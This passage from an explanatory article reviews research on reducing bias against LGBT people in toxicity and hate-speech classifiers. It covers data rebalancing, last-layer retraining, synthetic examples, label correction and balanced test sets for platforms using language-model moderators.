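The smallest group had 12,731 comments, so equalising the groups meant discarding about four fifths of the training data. The resulting model performed as well as group DRO and trained about seven times as fast. Idrissi and colleagues therefore question the usual advice to "just collect more data".

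The worst result in the table, 51.2%, came from equalising only the number of toxic and harmless comments. Before any balancing, 16.4% of the comments that mentioned an identity were toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others. Equalising the totals would raise those shares to about 61% and 40%, so a mention of an identity would still be evidence of toxicity, and the training data would lose most of its harmless examples.

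Balancing "any identity" has a similar weakness for LGBT people. In the WILDS test set, 27% of the comments that mention LGBTQ people are toxic, compared with 9% of those that mention Christians. If the training data is similar, equalising the merged groups would leave most of that difference. Using finer groups leaves too few comments in each. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) tested several methods on 72 groups, including pairs of identities such as LGBTQ and Muslim. Every method did worse on these than on the original 16, even group DRO, which had the identity labels during training.

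More recent work suggests that a developer may need to rebalance only a small part of the data. The last layer of a network turns the features from earlier layers into a verdict. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a developer retrains only this layer, using comments the model hasn't seen. Earlier researchers had found that this helped the worst-served groups even when the new comments were as uneven as the old ones, so the improvement seemed to require no rebalancing.

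Hill and colleagues found that the gains came mainly from better balance between groups in the new comments, not from a side effect of how networks are trained, as they had first suspected. On Civil Comments, they drew the new comments from half of the validation set, or about 22,600 comments. When they controlled the balance, retraining the last layer gave worst-group accuracy very close to that of training the whole model at the same balance. So BERT had probably learned the features it needed to tell harmless comments about identity groups from abusive ones, and the uneven data had mostly led it to weigh those features badly. Hill and colleagues merged all identities into one category, as Idrissi and colleagues had, so this remains untested for LGBT people alone.

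### Writing the missing examples

Wikipedia can supply harmless sentences but few examples of abuse aimed at transgender people, so researchers have tried generating the missing examples. In *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness* (2025), Casula and Tonelli added about 30,000 synthetic posts to 1,000 posts from Measuring Hate Speech. Some of the synthetic posts came from language models, and others were copies of the original posts with crude edits, such as swapping in a synonym or deleting a random word. Casula and Tonelli trained DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on each mixture. The table gives F1 scores for the hateful class.

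| Training data | Posts about sexuality | Posts about gender | HateCheck, gay people | HateCheck, transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 posts | 0.756 | 0.635 | 0.252 | 0.101 |
| With crudely edited copies | 0.806 | 0.687 | 0.590 | 0.485 |
| With language-model text, best of 24 set-ups | 0.801 | 0.682 | 0.424 | 0.240 |

The edited copies did best, even though the last row picks the highest score in each column from 24 attempts. Casula and Tonelli suggest that small changes make a model more robust, while generated text adds noise. Much of the gain needed no new examples, since just repeating the 1,000 posts raised the score for sexuality to 0.787. The HateCheck scores remained poor, given that a detector that flagged every sentence would score above 0.8.

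Sexuality had the highest score of the seven categories before the researchers added any data, although posts about race and gender were more common. Posts about disability were rare, but that category also scored well. These results are further evidence that the number of posts about a group doesn't determine how well a detector handles those posts.

Telling a generator to write about a group doesn't guarantee that it will. Two annotators checked a sample and found that, in the set-ups that produced usable text, between 36% and 72% of texts matched the requested category. One text requested about age was an insult against white men. A developer who counted requests would wrongly think the corpus was balanced.

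*Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection* (Casula and Tonelli, 2023) found that generated text had unreliable benefits and unpredictable effects on bias towards particular words. *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection* (Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues, 2024) found that synthetic data greatly reduced the representation of some identity groups, which works against rebalancing. According to *ToxiGAN* (2026), methods that use language models or back-translation (translating a text into another language and back) tend to dilute the text's meaning. In one example, back-translation turned the insult "retarded" into "delayed". An earlier version of Casula and Tonelli's 2025 study was more positive, finding that mixing generated texts with crudely edited ones tended to work best.

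The largest recent attempt, *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. The researchers had eight language models write posts about 34 groups in the voices of 2,285 invented speakers. They labelled the posts with several automated judges and selected 67,000, balanced by group. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters, on this set raised its average F1 over four outside benchmarks from 70.7 to 78.4. The fine-tuned model beat Llama Guard 3, which has the same architecture, on three of the four.

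Training on texts about all the groups also helped the worst-served groups more than training only on texts about them. In experiments by Yoder and colleagues, training on abuse of other groups was a poor substitute for training on abuse of LGBTQ+ people, but it may still be a useful supplement.

Zhang and colleagues also give a reason to be careful about assuming which group a detector serves worst. On the HateBench texts, Llama Guard 3 had its lowest F1 score for posts about sexuality, 78.3, compared with 89.6 for religion, and it missed 27% of the hateful posts about sexuality. But the lowest score for any individual group was for straight people, at 63.5. A developer who responded by adding more examples of abuse of gay people to the training data might be targeting the wrong group.

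### Correcting the labels

Rebalancing usually leaves the labels as they are. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested whether weakening the associations in a corpus is enough. They took 86,000 tweets from the collection by Founta and colleagues, selected a third of them in several different ways, and fine-tuned RoBERTa on each subset. For each subset, they measured how strongly identity words such as "gay" and "Muslim" correlated with the toxic label, and the model's false positive rate on tweets containing those words.

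| Training tweets | Correlation of identity words with toxicity | False positive rate on tweets with identity words |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.045 | 10.2% |
| A random third | 0.035 | 9.3% |
| The third the model found hardest | 0.008 | 6.3% |
| The third the model found easiest | 0.077 | 5.9% |

Training on only the hard tweets nearly eliminated the correlation and reduced false positives, as the argument for rebalancing predicts. But the easy tweets had the strongest correlation, and the model trained on them had the lowest false positive rate, although it was also worse overall at classifying tweets with identity words. Zhou and colleagues conclude that weaker associations in the data do not necessarily make a model less biased. The test contained only 602 tweets with identity words, and the correlations were weak to begin with, so the result qualifies the causal claim rather than refuting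 it.

The researchers then tried changing the labels, in an experiment on dialect. They used a language model to translate tweets from African American English into what they call white-aligned English. If a detector classified the translated version as harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless too, which changed 954 of 8,260 toxic labels. The false positive rate on tweets in African American English fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, a bigger drop than any filtering method achieved. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% of them on average.

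This method can't carry over directly to bias against LGBT people, because it relies on rewriting a tweet in another dialect without changing its meaning, and replacing "gay" with "straight" does change the meaning. Zhou and colleagues also warn against using the method outside research, partly because the language model may itself handle the dialect badly.

Goyal and colleagues tested this more directly for LGBT people by training separate models on the same comments, with labels from different raters. The model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels was less likely than the control model to rank harmless comments containing "queer" or "homosexual" above toxic comments without the word. For "gay", the improvement was slight. Since the comments were identical, mislabelling must account for some of the over-flagging.

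Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, compared word associations across four platforms and concluded that different associations may also need different fixes. Balancing harmless and hateful uses makes sense for "gay", which isn't evidence of hostility. A slur is evidence of abuse in most posts, so removing its association with hate altogether would leave many attacks undetected.

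### When users can't edit the data

A platform that gives a language model a written policy usually has no access to the model's training data, so it can't measure how often that data mentions transgender people or rebalance it. Perspective's customers never could either.

If the model's weights are public, the platform can still rebalance in the ordinary sense by fine-tuning the model on a balanced set, as Zhang and colleagues did with Llama 3.1. This takes labelled examples and computing power, and it loses some of the convenience of written policies, because a new rule may require new training data. The platform would also have to test whether the model follows a changed policy as well as it did before fine-tuning.

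A platform without access to a model's weights can still balance the examples in its prompt. If the only example about a gay person is an attack, the prompt is uneven in the same way as the training data, and adding "I am a gay man" as an example of a permitted post reduces the imbalance. A few examples can't cover the many uses of a word like "gay", though. The platform can also add definitions, but Chance and Chang found that these had mixed results for reclaimed slurs.

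*Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) explores giving a language model a simulated identity, inside or outside the group a post targets, instead of recruiting annotators from that group. But the model's simulation of a gay reader's reaction comes from the same unexamined training text, and real LGBT annotators often disagree with one another.

A platform can always balance its test data. Idrissi and colleagues found that identity labels mattered more for choosing between trained models than for training them. Choosing models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method, on average over their four benchmarks. A platform makes a similar decision when it chooses between two language models or two wordings of a policy, and it can do so without access to anyone's training data.

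Such a test needs enough harmless and hateful posts about each group, with gay and transgender people counted separately, and the platform has to repeat it whenever the policy or the model changes. In Wang and Song's audit, one definition slightly reduced a model's excess of missed attacks on women but more than doubled its excess of missed attacks on immigrants. A platform that had tested only attacks on women would have considered that definition an improvement.
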